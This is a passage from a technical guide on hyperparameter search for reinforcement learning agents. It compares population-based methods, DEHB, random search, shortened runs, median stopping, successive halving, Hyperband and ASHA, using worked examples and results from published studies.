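According to Eimer and colleagues, the original method worked well only with populations of about 64 or more. PB2, a later version, chooses new values with Bayesian optimisation instead of random perturbations, which allows populations as small as four. BGT extends PB2 by starting with some full-length runs to give the model better data and by restarting the model when progress stalls. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) and *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) are more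 recent variants.

### Ten runs against 125

In their ten-run searches, Eimer and colleagues compared random search and PB2 with DEHB, which starts many short runs, continues the promising ones, and makes new configurations by combining earlier ones. They also compared the results with the best single run from their 125-run sweeps. The table gives the average score of five searches over the full set of hyper-parameters; lower scores are better.

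| | DEHB | PB2 | Random search | Best run in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on Acrobot | 71 | 305 | 83 | 81 |
| SAC on Pendulum | 112 | 78 | 144 | 117 |

DEHB beat the sweep on both tasks. Random search came close to the sweep on Acrobot but did worse on Pendulum. PB2 had the best result on Pendulum and by far the worst on Acrobot. In most of PB2's searches over larger sets, the configuration changed at most once during training, so these searches made little use of PB2's ability to find a schedule.

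A "run" here appears to mean training once on one seed, since the DEHB and PB2 scores match the one-seed results elsewhere in the paper. The searches therefore used about a twelfth of the sweeps' compute. But the sweeps deliberately included many extreme values to measure each hyper-parameter's effect. Eimer and colleagues did not test grid search in this experiment, so the result does not show how well a sensible ten-run grid would have done.

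### Sixteen and 64 runs against 810

In a larger comparison, Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on three Brax robots and IDAAC on three Procgen games, all harder tasks. Procgen is a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, and IDAAC is a relative of PPO with separate networks for the policy and the value function. The baselines were the published, hand-tuned configurations. They ran each search method three times per environment. Each search had a budget of 16 or 64 full runs, and they tested the best configuration it found on ten new seeds.

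They then ranked the methods in each environment. The best average receives rank 1, as does any method within the winner's standard deviation, and the next method takes the next free rank. These are the reported averages over three environments, with dashes where the paper gives no rank:

| | DEHB | Hand-tuned baseline | Random search | PB2 | BGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brax, 16 runs | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | – | – |
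| Brax, 64 runs | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 | – | 3 |
| Procgen, 16 runs | 1.7 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Procgen, 64 runs | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

DEHB has the best rank in every row, but the ranks hide some differences because close scores count as ties. On Brax with 64 runs, DEHB's average score was higher than the baseline's on all three robots, including 8,039 against 6,904 on HalfCheetah. On Procgen with 64 runs, it won clearly on Bigfish, with 9.4 against 6.8. The baseline had the higher average on Climber (4.1 against 3.9) and Plunder (11.8 against 8.7), but DEHB still gets a perfect 1.0 because both gaps fall within the baseline's standard deviation. Some ranks are also wrong. BGT's 3.8 cannot be an average of three whole numbers, and the published scores would give DEHB at most 1.3 on Procgen with 16 runs, instead of 1.7.

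The population methods had the worst failures. With 64 runs, BGT scored 456 on HalfCheetah and 132 on Humanoid, where the baseline scored 6,904 and 3,235. On Ant, only one of its three searches found a good configuration. Eimer and colleagues think BGT would do better with more compute, because they turned off its restarts to stay within the budget. PB2 reached 26.1 on Bigfish during a 16-run search but only 3.4 on fresh seeds. Random search also had trouble on Ant, where it scored 5,165 in testing with 16 runs, the best of any method, but only 669 with 64.

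Eimer and colleagues put IDAAC's original tuning at 810 runs, more than 12 times the 64 runs in the larger budget for their automated searches. But their searches used five seeds, so a "run" in their budgets seems to mean training one configuration at full length on all five. In that case, their budgets of 16 and 64 runs amount to 80 and 320 trainings.

The IDAAC paper, *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021), lists three values for each of three hyper-parameters and six for each of two others. A full grid would have 972 configurations, or exactly 810 if one of the longer lists had five values. So 810 may be a count of configurations, although Raileanu co-wrote both papers and could have had better records. The appendix doesn't give the number of seeds or games in the search. The saving is 810 / 320, or about 2.5-fold, if each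 configuration had one seed, and the full 12-fold if each had five.

The searches also covered a different space from the original grid. IDAAC can make several policy updates between updates to its value network, and the hand-tuned interval was 32 policy updates for Bigfish and 8 for Plunder. The automated searches covered only intervals from 1 to 5, so no method could have found the baseline's configuration for either game. This may have lowered DEHB's score on Plunder.

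### Evidence from more tasks

Six environments are too few to determine which method is best. Becktepe and colleagues tested four methods on 21 environments for PPO, 13 for DQN and 8 for SAC, including Atari games, robots, mazes and classic control tasks. The methods were random search, PBT, the Bayesian optimisation tool SMAC, and SMAC combined with Hyperband, which DEHB also uses to stop weak runs. Each method had a budget of 32 full runs, with three seeds for every configuration.

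The two versions of SMAC had the best overall average, but only because they beat random search and PBT on DQN. No method was clearly ahead on PPO, and random search did about as well as SMAC on SAC. PBT was the weakest method overall. Becktepe and colleagues were surprised that random search came so close to SMAC, because SMAC usually beats it in supervised learning.

They suggest the reason is that Bayesian optimisation relies on similar configurations having similar scores. For DQN on CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, configurations with high returns were right beside near-failures, so a good result was little help in predicting the scores of its neighbours. Eimer and colleagues had found fairly smooth changes in their own experiments, but they mostly varied one hyper-parameter at a time. Both patterns probably occur, and a researcher with a new task won't know which one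 to expect.

### Tuning within a single run

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ULTHO*, take the idea of changing hyper-parameters during training further and use only one agent. Before each update, their method picks a hyper-parameter to change and then one of three values for it. Both choices go to the option with the highest

Q + c × √(log t / N),

where Q is the average return that the value network predicted after recent uses of that option, N is how often the method has chosen it, t is the number of choices so far, and c sets the weight on rarely tried options. This rule comes from bandit problems, in which a player must learn which of several slot machines pays best.

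On five Atari games, ULTHO used 10 million steps per game, while the other search methods used 320 million each. It beat PPO's published configuration on all five and had the highest score of any method on two. On Procgen, it used 25 million steps, compared with 100 million for populations of four. Its average normalised score was 56.0, compared with 44.6 for PB2 and 40.4 for PPO with published values. PBT averaged 33.6, so it did worse than PPO with the published values.

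Yuan and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from other papers, so some of the difference may come from the code. Their extended version, Relay-ULTHO, repeats the search on two selected hyper-parameters, for a stated total of 30 million steps on Atari. The paper also reports the best of six settings of c and the averaging window, and counting all six would bring the total to 180 million steps. On three small mazes, plain ULTHO did not beat PPO.

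ULTHO also has an advantage because the three values it tries for each hyper-parameter are near ones that earlier researchers had already tuned. Its choices may also be biased. An agent's returns usually rise as it trains, so an option that ULTHO happens to use late may get credit for what the agent learned earlier. Averaging the returns from only an option's recent uses reduces this effect but may not remove it.

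### Choosing a method for a small budget

Random search is a sensible default for about 27 configurations and more than two uncertain hyper-parameters. It needs no extra software, all its runs can go in parallel, and more complicated methods had no clear advantage on PPO and SAC at 32 runs. Bayesian optimisation is worth trying when runs have to go one after another anyway, since waiting for each result then adds no delay, and the case for it is strongest with DQN. Population methods make more sense for a researcher who wants a hyper-parameter schedule and has enough compute for a large population.

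DEHB has the best results at 16 and 64 runs, but it tries so many configurations by training most of them for only a small part of a full run. Whether this works on a new task depends on how well early scores predict final ones.

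## Shortening every run: how few training steps are enough

The simplest way to try more configurations is to make every run shorter. Researchers often train the default configuration once, note where its learning curve flattens, and run the whole search at that length. If PPO levels off on a new robot after 400,000 of the usual one million steps, each run takes 40% of the compute, so the compute for 27 full-length runs is enough for 67 shorter ones. Shorter runs are useful only if the configuration that leads at 400,000 steps is also the best, or close to the best, at one million. The default configuration's curve can't show this, because it contains no information about how the other configurations compare.

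### Convergence and ranking

To find where a curve flattens, a researcher needs a definition of convergence. One workable definition uses a full-length run, evaluated regularly and averaged over seeds. The plateau is the mean of the last five evaluations, and the run has converged at the first of five consecutive evaluations within 5% of the plateau. The 5% should be a share of the gap between the plateau and an untrained agent's score, since a percentage of the score itself means little when returns can be negative. If an untrained agent scores −200 and the plateau is 1,800, the margin is 100 points. If the standard error is also 100 points, evaluations will keep falling outside the margin by chance, so the researcher needs more seeds or a wider margin.

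The plateau has to come from a long run. A short run can look flat because the agent hasn't yet found any reward.

The runs in a search need to be long enough for the ranking of configurations to stop changing, at least near the top. The ranking can settle long before any run converges, if the better configurations pull ahead early and stay ahead. It can also change after the default configuration has converged, because slower configurations are still improving.

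In supervised learning, the ranking of configurations often settles very early. In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) trained 200 random configurations for one epoch (one pass through the training data), then trained the best three for 100 epochs. This took 500 epochs, compared with 20,000 for training all 200 in full, and the final error was about the same. One epoch was already enough to tell good models from bad ones. They also describe how such a method can fail through "short-horizon bias", where the search discards configurations that start slowly, even if they would have finished first.

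This bias is more of a concern in reinforcement learning because settings that learn slowly at first also gather different data from those that learn quickly. A researcher can measure the bias on a new task before choosing a run length.

### A procedure for choosing the length

1. Pick five or six configurations that differ as much as the search ranges allow. Include likely slow learners, such as the lowest learning rate and the strongest exploration. Train each at full length on several seeds and record its score at regular checkpoints.
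2. At each checkpoint, rank the configurations by average score and compute the rank correlation with the final order: 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of configurations and d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.
3. At each checkpoint, take the leading configuration's final score and subtract it from the best final score. This estimates the selection regret, the performance lost by choosing at that point.
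4. Choose the shortest length at which the regret is acceptable and remains so at every later checkpoint.
5. Run the search at that length, then train the best few configurations at full length and choose between them on those results.

The following scores are illustrative averages over four seeds for PPO on a walking robot. Each row changes one hyper-parameter from the default.

| Configuration | 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
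|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (learning rate 0.0003) | 600 | 1,400 | 1,950 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,750 | 1,700 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 200 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,950 | 2,300 | 2,400 |
| Discount factor 0.97 | 800 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.03 | 300 | 900 | 1,700 | 2,050 | 2,150 | 2,200 |
| Clip range 0.4 | 900 | 1,600 | 1,900 | 1,400 | 900 | 600 |

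If an untrained agent scores about zero, the default setting converges at 400,000 steps, where its score comes within 100 points of its plateau. The learning rate of 0.0001 ranks last at 400,000 steps, although it ranks first by the end of training.

| Steps | Rank correlation with final order | Leader | Leader's final score | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −0.83 | Learning rate 0.001 | 1,700 | 700 |
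| 200,000 | −0.71 | Learning rate 0.001 | 1,700 | 700 |
| 400,000 | −0.43 | Default | 2,000 | 400 |
| 600,000 | 0.83 | Entropy coefficient 0.03 | 2,200 | 200 |
| 800,000 | 1.00 | Learning rate 0.0001 | 2,400 | 0 |

At 600,000 steps, for example, one configuration is two places from its final rank, two are one place away, and the other three are at their final rank. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210 = 0.83.

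Picking the winner directly from the short runs takes 800,000 steps per run. If the top three settings then get full-length runs, 600,000 is enough, because the top three at that point include the eventual winner. Even with those full-length runs, 400,000 steps are too few. The top three at that point are the default, the wide clip range and the high learning rate, and the best of them finishes 400 points behind the low learning rate.

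It helps to compute both regret and correlation, because they can disagree. The correlation is affected by changes in order among configurations that nobody would choose, while the regret depends only on the early leader, which may be ahead by luck. At 600,000 steps the top three scores are 2,050, 2,000 and 1,950. If the difference between two four-seed averages has a standard error of about 140, as in the earlier example, the order of these three is mostly noise, and it would be unwise to keep only one of them.

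Both measures also look somewhat better than they should, because the checkpoint and final scores come from the same runs. A lucky seed can raise a configuration's score at both 600,000 steps and one million. With enough seeds, the researcher can avoid this by ranking the configurations by checkpoint score on half the seeds and by final score on the other half.

Running a pilot first and then shortening the remaining runs saves a modest number of steps. A full-length search of 27 configurations on four seeds takes 108 million steps. With the pilot, the six pilot configurations take 24 million, the other 21 take 50.4 million at the shorter length, and continuing three finalists to full length adds at most 4.8 million. The total is at most 79.2 million, a saving of about 27%. The saving rises to 36% with 100 configurations and can never reach 40%. For a search of ten configurations on a task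 like this one, the researcher might as well run everything at full length. The pilot saves more steps on tasks where the ranking settles early, but the researcher has to run a pilot to find out whether it does.

### What a short run misses

As the example shows, a run length that suits the default biases the search, because it cuts off slower-learning configurations while they are still improving. The search then tends to return the default or something faster, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the default was already well tuned. Performance with a learning rate of 0.0001 is still rising at one million steps, so even the full-length comparison may understate how well that setting can do.

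Short runs also miss late collapses. The robot trained with a clip range of 0.4 ranks second at 400,000 steps but last at the end of training.

Short runs can also give misleading rankings when a task requires exploration. Suppose a maze gives a reward only after the agent has found a key and opened a door. For the first 300,000 steps, every configuration may score close to zero, so any ranking at that stage is noise. If a large entropy coefficient affects early scores at all, it often lowers them, because the agent spends steps on actions it already estimates to be poor. The benefit comes later, if the extra exploration leads the agent to the key.

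The effect of run length on the learning-rate schedule is easy to overlook. Many implementations lower the learning rate linearly to zero at the last planned step. After 400,000 steps, a run planned for one million still has 60% of its initial learning rate, while a run planned for 400,000 has reached zero. The two runs have trained differently from the start, despite having taken the same number of steps with otherwise identical settings.

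The researcher should therefore choose between keeping the full-length schedule but stopping early and compressing the schedule to fit the shorter run. Stopping early is usually easier, because the checkpoints of the pilot runs then match the search runs exactly. If the search compresses the schedule, the pilot needs separate complete runs at each candidate length. Testing 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000 steps this way adds two million steps to the one million that each pilot seed already takes, tripling the total.

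Short tuning runs are harder to rely on when an agent must keep learning in a changing environment, because early data may not resemble later data. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, allowed tuning on only k percent of the experiment's data. DQN and SAC generally performed poorly, while methods that help a network keep its plasticity, its ability to keep fitting new targets, did surprisingly well. Part of the problem with short tuning runs may therefore be that some algorithms become worse at learning over a long run, which a short run cannot reveal.

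### Rainbow in short runs

Atari papers report training length sometimes in agent steps and sometimes in frames. Agents normally choose an action once every four frames, so one agent step is four frames. Keeping track of the units makes it easier to follow the earlier example, in which retuning Rainbow for short runs reversed its defeat by SimPLe.

| Runs | Agent steps | Game frames |
|---|---|---|
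| "Atari 100k" benchmark | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Long runs by Obando-Ceron and colleagues | 10 million | 40 million |
| Original Rainbow | 50 million | 200 million |

SimPLe learns to predict what the game will show next and trains its policy mostly inside the resulting simulation. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, gave it 102,400 agent steps, or just under two hours of play. They retuned Rainbow for comparison, but only on one game, Pong, and in runs of one million steps, about ten times the length of the test. SimPLe's lead also depended on run length, since ordinary PPO had caught up with it by 500,000 steps.

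Rainbow's original hyper-parameter values are a poor fit for runs of 100,000 steps. The agent waits 20,000 steps before its first update, to fill the replay buffer, and then updates its network every fourth step. That wait is negligible in a run of 50 million steps, but it takes up a fifth of a 100,000-step run and leaves room for only 20,000 updates.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, adapted Rainbow to the shorter length, and the result became known as DER (data-efficient Rainbow). It starts updating after 1,600 steps and then updates at every step, which allows 98,400 updates. They also lengthened the multi-step return, the number of steps of actual reward that the agent adds up before relying on its own value estimate, from 3 to 20. Their list of settings includes a smaller network and a learning rate of 0.0001 instead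 of 0.0000625 as well.

DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and exceeded it by about 25% at 100,000. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. Updating at every step made a larger difference than using longer returns. Updating every fourth step with batches four times as large, which replays the same amount of data, worked significantly worse.

The list also contains a schedule of the kind described above. Rainbow replays some stored steps more often than others and corrects for this with an exponent that rises from 0.4 to 1 over the planned run. After 100,000 steps of a 50-million-step plan, the exponent is only 0.4012, whereas at the end of a complete DER run it is 1.

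Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, separately retuned Rainbow, using eight updates per step. The retuned version and SimPLe each won 13 of the 26 games, and the retuned version beat the Rainbow baseline from the SimPLe experiments on all 26. In Kielak's results, Rainbow with its standard hyper-parameter values scored below random play on 12 of the games after 100,000 steps.

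### The same values at 100,000 and 10 million steps

The Rainbow example covers one algorithm and a handful of changes. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a broader test, varying their 12 hyper-parameters in runs of 100,000 agent steps and of 40 million frames, which is 10 million agent steps. (Their paper once calls the longer runs "40M updates", but it means frames.) They used DER and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN also adapted to the 100,000-step benchmark. The long runs had 100 times as many steps but took only about 12 times as long, one to two days instead of two to four hours.

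Their THC score works for run lengths in the same way as for games. Suppose a researcher tests three values of the update period, the number of steps between network updates, and obtains these illustrative confidence intervals:

| Update period | Short runs | Rank | Long runs | Rank | Change in rank | Change ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–70 | 1 | 100–130 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40–50 | 2 | 120–150 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
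| 8 | 20–30 | 3 | 200–220 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |

In the long runs, the intervals for 1 and 4 overlap, so both values get rank 2.5. The THC score is the mean of the last column, (0.75 + 0.25 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.67. This score suggests the update period needs retuning for long runs.

The THC score is less useful for deciding whether a short search would pick the right value. In the earlier example with a score of 0.33, only the two losing learning rates swapped places, so the selection regret was zero. The score can also be misleadingly low. If every interval overlaps at both lengths, all three values get rank 2 both times and the score is zero, but only because the experiment was too noisy to separate them.

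Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best values mostly did not carry over from short runs to long ones. The two hyper-parameters that most needed retuning were the update period and Adam's ε. In short runs, updating at every step was best and updating every six steps did poorly, but in long runs updating every six steps did much better than updating at every step. Adam's ε, which few people think of tuning, is a small constant that the optimiser adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. Values below 0.00015 worked best in short runs, and 0.015 worked best in long ones.

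Several other settings also ranked differently in short and long runs. Shrinking the network's convolutional layers to a quarter their usual width gave the worst results at 100,000 steps and the best at 10 million. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, hurt performance in short runs when applied to the dense layers but was the best option in long runs. Multi-step returns of about 10 steps worked best in short runs, whereas DER did best with a single step in long runs.

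This is strong evidence against tuning at 1% of the final length. It is weaker evidence against cutting a run from one million steps to 600,000, because the study tested no intermediate lengths. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tried more values in the short runs, then picked by hand the ones they considered most informative for the long runs. This could have hidden some reversals, since a value that did badly at 100,000 steps may never have been tested for longer. It could also make reversals look more common than they are, if the researchers preferred values with interesting differences.

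The results also depend on the default values. Both agents' defaults came from the short benchmark, so a long run that changed one hyper-parameter kept short-run values for the rest. For example, a large Adam ε might help partly because the agent still updates at every step. Retuning all the hyper-parameters together at 10 million steps could produce different best values.

### Two searches in stages

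Some research groups do the short search first and confirm the leaders in longer runs. Loynd, Fernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Working Memory Graphs*, did this for an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets:

1. They carried out 60 separate searches with runs of 1.5 million steps, using a guided form of random search.
2. They took the best 25 configurations and started 20 new runs of each, for 10 million steps.
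3. They kept the single best configuration and tried ten rates of lowering its learning rate, training each agent to a total of 20 million steps.

The second stage alone took 25 × 20 × 10 million = 5 billion steps, so this was a large search. Its structure is still useful on a smaller scale, because the finalists were tested again in new and longer runs. The first stage did not remove all the slow learners, since the winning learning rate, 0.000016, was the fourth lowest of the 11 candidates. But each finalist had to do well within 1.5 million steps, 7.5% of the final length, and the paper does not compare the rankings at different lengths.

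The last stage has the edge problem from the section on grids, because the best decay factor, 0.98, was the largest one tried. The ten factors start at 0.6, and each multiplies the learning rate every 100,000 steps. Over the last 10 million steps, 100 multiplications by 0.98 leave 13% of the learning rate, while the next largest factor, 0.93, leaves 0.07%. Runs with the other nine factors had therefore almost stopped learning well before the end, and a factor between 0.98 and 1 might have done better still.

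For their other tasks, Loynd and colleagues tuned at full length. They tuned one of these, a path-finding task, separately for experiments of 1 million and 20 million steps. A standard recurrent network used for comparison had the same learning rate and discount factor at both lengths, but its entropy coefficient was 0.1 for the short runs and 0.02 for the long ones. This is weak evidence that only some hyper-parameters need retuning, because a hyper-parameter that hardly matters can end up at different values by chance.

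Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, made a larger jump between stages. They trained 1,296 configurations of A3C, an older relative of PPO that gathers experience with several copies of the agent at once, for 8 million steps each. None learned to solve all 72 versions of the task. They then trained the best 12 for 200 million steps, and one succeeded.

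The first stage took about 10.4 billion steps and the second 2.4 billion. Training all 1,296 configurations for 200 million steps each would have taken 259 billion, about 20 times as many. The short runs ended far from convergence, but they still placed a successful configuration among the top 12. That configuration may also have been the leader at 8 million steps. The published values for the two differ only in the discount factor, which is 0.99 for the leader and 0.09 for the final winner, and 0.09 may be a misprint because it was not among the values searched. Nobody knows how many of the 1,284 discarded configurations would also have succeeded.

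In the same study, Becker and colleagues trained 384 configurations of DQN for 100,000 steps on a much easier version of the task, then the best 16 for 1 million, and none succeeded. This doesn't establish that DQN can't learn the task, because the 16 finalists were the fastest starters and their final runs were an eighth as long as the shortest A3C runs. A useful check in this situation is to give full-length runs to a few configurations chosen at random from those that did badly in the first stage. If one of them overtakes the finalists, the first stage was too short.

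### Predicting good values for a larger budget

If the best value changes regularly with the budget, a researcher may be able to predict it instead of assuming that it stays the same. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) reports such a pattern for SAC and two other algorithms that learn action-value functions from a replay buffer. Its central quantity is the updates-to-data ratio, σ, which is the number of network updates per environment step. σ is 1/4 for Rainbow and 1 for DER.

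A higher σ extracts more learning from each step, but it also makes the network more likely to overfit to old data and to lose plasticity. Smaller batches reduce the first risk and lower learning rates the second. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best value of each falls as a power law:

best batch size ≈ (b / σ)^a,

with another pair of constants, a and b, for the learning rate. As an illustration, suppose the best batch size is 512 at σ = 1 and 256 at σ = 4. A fourfold increase in σ halves the batch size, so a = 0.5, and the formula predicts 128 at σ = 16.

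The procedure starts with sweeps over batch size and learning rate at several values of σ. The two can be swept separately because their best values showed almost no correlation. The researcher then fits the two power laws, uses them to set batch size and learning rate for a wider range of σ, and measures how much data each σ needs to reach a target return. A further fit predicts the best σ for a larger combined budget of data and compute.

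Rybkin and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated control tasks. They left the two largest budgets out of the last fit, which still predicted good values of σ for them. They also compared the fitted batch sizes and learning rates with the usual practice of tuning at one ratio, here σ = 2, and using those values at every ratio. The fitted values did better at the other ratios, and their advantage grew as σ increased.

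These results do not give a general rule for longer runs. The two power laws relate hyper-parameters to updates per step, not to the number of steps, and the study did not vary the discount factor, the amount of exploration or the network size. For batch size and learning rate, the study fitted ratios of 1 to 8 and tested only slightly beyond them, down to 0.5. A low target return also favours configurations that start fast, much as a short run does.

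The fits also take many runs. For SAC, the sweeps covered at least 19 settings per task, which comes to at least 152 runs if each setting had the eight seeds mentioned in the paper. That many runs makes sense for someone who will train the same agent at many different budgets. A researcher with 27 configurations can still look for a trend in the runs already done. If the best learning rate is 0.001 at 200,000 steps and 0.0005 at 400,000, the finalists for a run of one million steps should include some lower rates, even if they score worse at the end of the short runs.

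## Stopping weak runs during the search

A search can train some configurations for more steps than others. In their staged searches, Loynd, Becker and their colleagues trained many configurations briefly, then gave longer runs only to the best ones. Early-stopping methods automate this during the search. They can save far more compute than shortening every run, but they may also stop a configuration that learns slowly at first and would have ended up the best.

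### The median stopping rule

The simplest method, the median stopping rule, compares each run with earlier runs at the same point in training (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017, *Google Vizier*). At step s, the software averages each completed run's scores from the start up to step s, then stops the current run if its best score so far is below the median of those averages.

The six configurations from the walking-robot example in the previous section show how this works. Suppose the configuration with the low learning rate, which would rank first with a final score of 2,400, runs after the other five have finished, and the software records scores every 200,000 steps. These numbers are illustrative.

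| Check at | Median of the five running averages | Best score of the low learning rate so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 steps | 1,400 | 500 | Stop |
| 400,000 steps | 1,675 | 1,300 | Stop |
| 600,000 steps | 1,633 | 1,950 | Continue |

The rule stops the best configuration if the first check comes at 200,000 steps, but keeps it if the first check comes at 600,000. Implementations therefore include a grace period, during which they stop no runs. Ray, a widely used library for running experiments on many machines, has a default grace period of 60 seconds and also waits until it has results from three runs. In a four-hour run, 60 seconds is 0.4% of training, so the default is far too short. Counting the grace period in environment steps is also better than counting it in seconds, because the speed of the machine then doesn't affect which runs survive.

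The rule can let a run continue after it collapses, because it uses each run's best score rather than its latest. The robot with a clip range of 0.4 peaks at 1,900 and ends at 600. If the other five runs have finished, the median of their averages never rises above 1,750, so the software trains the collapsed robot to the end.

Golovin and colleagues found that random search with the rule was two to three times as fast and still found the best run every time. They also replayed a large set of finished runs in random order, and the rule almost never stopped the run that finished best. The two tasks they name, training an image classifier and training a language model, are both supervised, so the results are weak evidence that the rule works for reinforcement learning.

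### Successive halving

Successive halving compares the runs in a search with one another, so it needs no completed runs to start with. Jamieson and Talwalkar brought it to hyper-parameter search in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015), adapting a 2013 method for finding the best of several noisy options. Their version drops the worst half in each round. Many later versions keep only a third:

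1. Train every configuration for a short time.
2. Rank the configurations by score and keep the best third.
3. Continue the survivors until each has had three times as many steps as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one configuration reaches full length.

With 27 configurations, one seed each and a full length of 2.7 million steps, the search looks like this:

| Round | Configurations | Steps reached | New steps per run | New steps in the round |
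|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.7 million |
| 2 | 9 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1.8 million |
| 3 | 3 | 900,000 | 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 1 | 2.7 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

The total is 8.1 million steps, the same as three full-length runs. Training all 27 configurations to the end would take 72.9 million, nine times as many. The total is this low only if each surviving run resumes from a checkpoint. Restarting the survivors in every round would raise it to 10.8 million. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's internal state and, for DQN and SAC, the replay buffer. Any learning-rate schedule should span the full 2.7 million steps from the start.

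The first cut removes 18 of the 27 configurations after less than 4% of full training. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, warn that the method works well only if the rankings at different training lengths are highly correlated. The last cut happens at 900,000 steps, so the final 1.8 million steps train only the winner. Training all three finalists to full length would let one that improves late win, but would bring the total to 11.7 million steps.

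### How Hyperband hedges over the first cut

Successive halving leaves the researcher to decide when to make the first cut. An early cut leaves enough compute for many configurations but relies on less informative scores. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) explains the trade-off with "envelopes", which are limits on how far a run's current score can be from its final one. Two configurations are certain to be in the right order once each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final values.

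In the robot example, the low learning rate finishes at 2,400 and the default at 2,000, so an early comparison is sure to rank them correctly once both are within 200 points of their final scores. The default gets that close by 400,000 steps, but the low learning rate takes until 800,000. Early cuts are therefore safest when curves settle quickly or final scores are far apart, though a researcher with a new task can't know either in advance.

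Hyperband deals with this by running successive halving several times with different first cuts. Each of these searches is a bracket. Let R be the full run length divided by the shortest one, let η be 3 if each cut keeps a third, and let S be log R / log η, rounded down. For each s from S down to 0, the bracket starts with

(S + 1) × η^s / (s + 1) configurations, rounded up,

and trains each for a fraction 1/η^s of the full length before the first cut. With R = 27 and η = 3, there are four brackets:

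| s | Configurations at each length | Total steps, resuming from checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 at 100,000; 9 at 300,000; 3 at 900,000; 1 at 2.7 million | 8.1 million |
| 2 | 12 at 300,000; 4 at 900,000; 1 at 2.7 million | 7.8 million |
| 1 | 6 at 900,000; 2 at 2.7 million | 9.0 million |
| 0 | 4 at 2.7 million | 10.8 million |

Together they test 49 configurations in 35.7 million steps, as many steps as about 13 full-length runs. The last bracket is ordinary random search.

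The next table compares Hyperband with two other uses of about the same compute. It gives the chance of finding a configuration from the best 5% of the search space in two extreme cases. In the first, the ranking at 100,000 steps is already correct. In the second, all the best configurations start slowly, and any cut before 900,000 steps removes them.

| Search | Early ranking correct | Best configurations start slowly |
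|---|---|---|
| First bracket four times (108 configurations) | over 99% | 0% |
| Hyperband (49 configurations) | 92% | 40% |
| Full-length runs only (13 configurations) | 49% | 49% |

Hyperband is never the best choice here, but it avoids the zero in the first row and does much better than full-length runs when early scores are informative.

Li and colleagues found the same trade-off on image classifiers. On a small digit-recognition task, the second most aggressive of five brackets did best when each was run alone, and Hyperband nearly matched it. On two of three larger tasks, repeating the most aggressive bracket did far better than every other method. Hyperband wasted compute on less aggressive brackets in those two tasks, because it was safe to stop weak runs early.

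### ASHA on several machines

With several machines, successive halving leaves some of them idle. Round 2 cannot begin until the slowest run in round 1 has finished, and by round 4 only one machine has work. ASHA (asynchronous successive halving), introduced in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018), removes the waiting. Whenever a machine becomes free, the software does the following:

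1. It looks at the runs that have reached 900,000 steps. If one is in the top third of those and has not yet continued, the machine continues it to the next length.
2. Otherwise, the software makes the same check at 300,000 steps, then at 100,000.
3. If no run qualifies, the machine starts a new configuration.

As soon as three configurations have finished 100,000 steps, the best of them can continue to 300,000. The researcher doesn't have to fix the number of configurations in advance and can stop the search at any time.

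ASHA bases its first promotions on very few comparisons. As *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) points out, it may promote configurations that are not in the top fraction. With 27 configurations in random order, the best of the first three is outside the overall top nine 28% of the time. This mistake wastes some steps, but configurations that miss an early promotion can still be promoted as more results come in.

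Franceschi and colleagues report that ASHA often does significantly better in practice than Hyperband or ordinary successive halving. It does so by keeping machines busy. A single machine has no idle time to remove, so it makes more sense to compare all 27 configurations before cutting any.

### Is early stopping safe in reinforcement learning?

Eimer and colleagues found that good configurations in their PPO sweeps tended to learn quickly, while bad ones fell behind soon after training began. They concluded that methods based on partial runs should not have major problems in reinforcement learning. The strong results of DEHB, which stops most of its runs early, fit this conclusion.

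But those curves are averages over five seeds, and the individual runs were much less orderly. Some collapsed, and some lucky runs of a mediocre configuration beat the best runs of a better one. Because the sweeps covered such wide ranges, they support a first cut of hopeless configurations better than later cuts among good ones.

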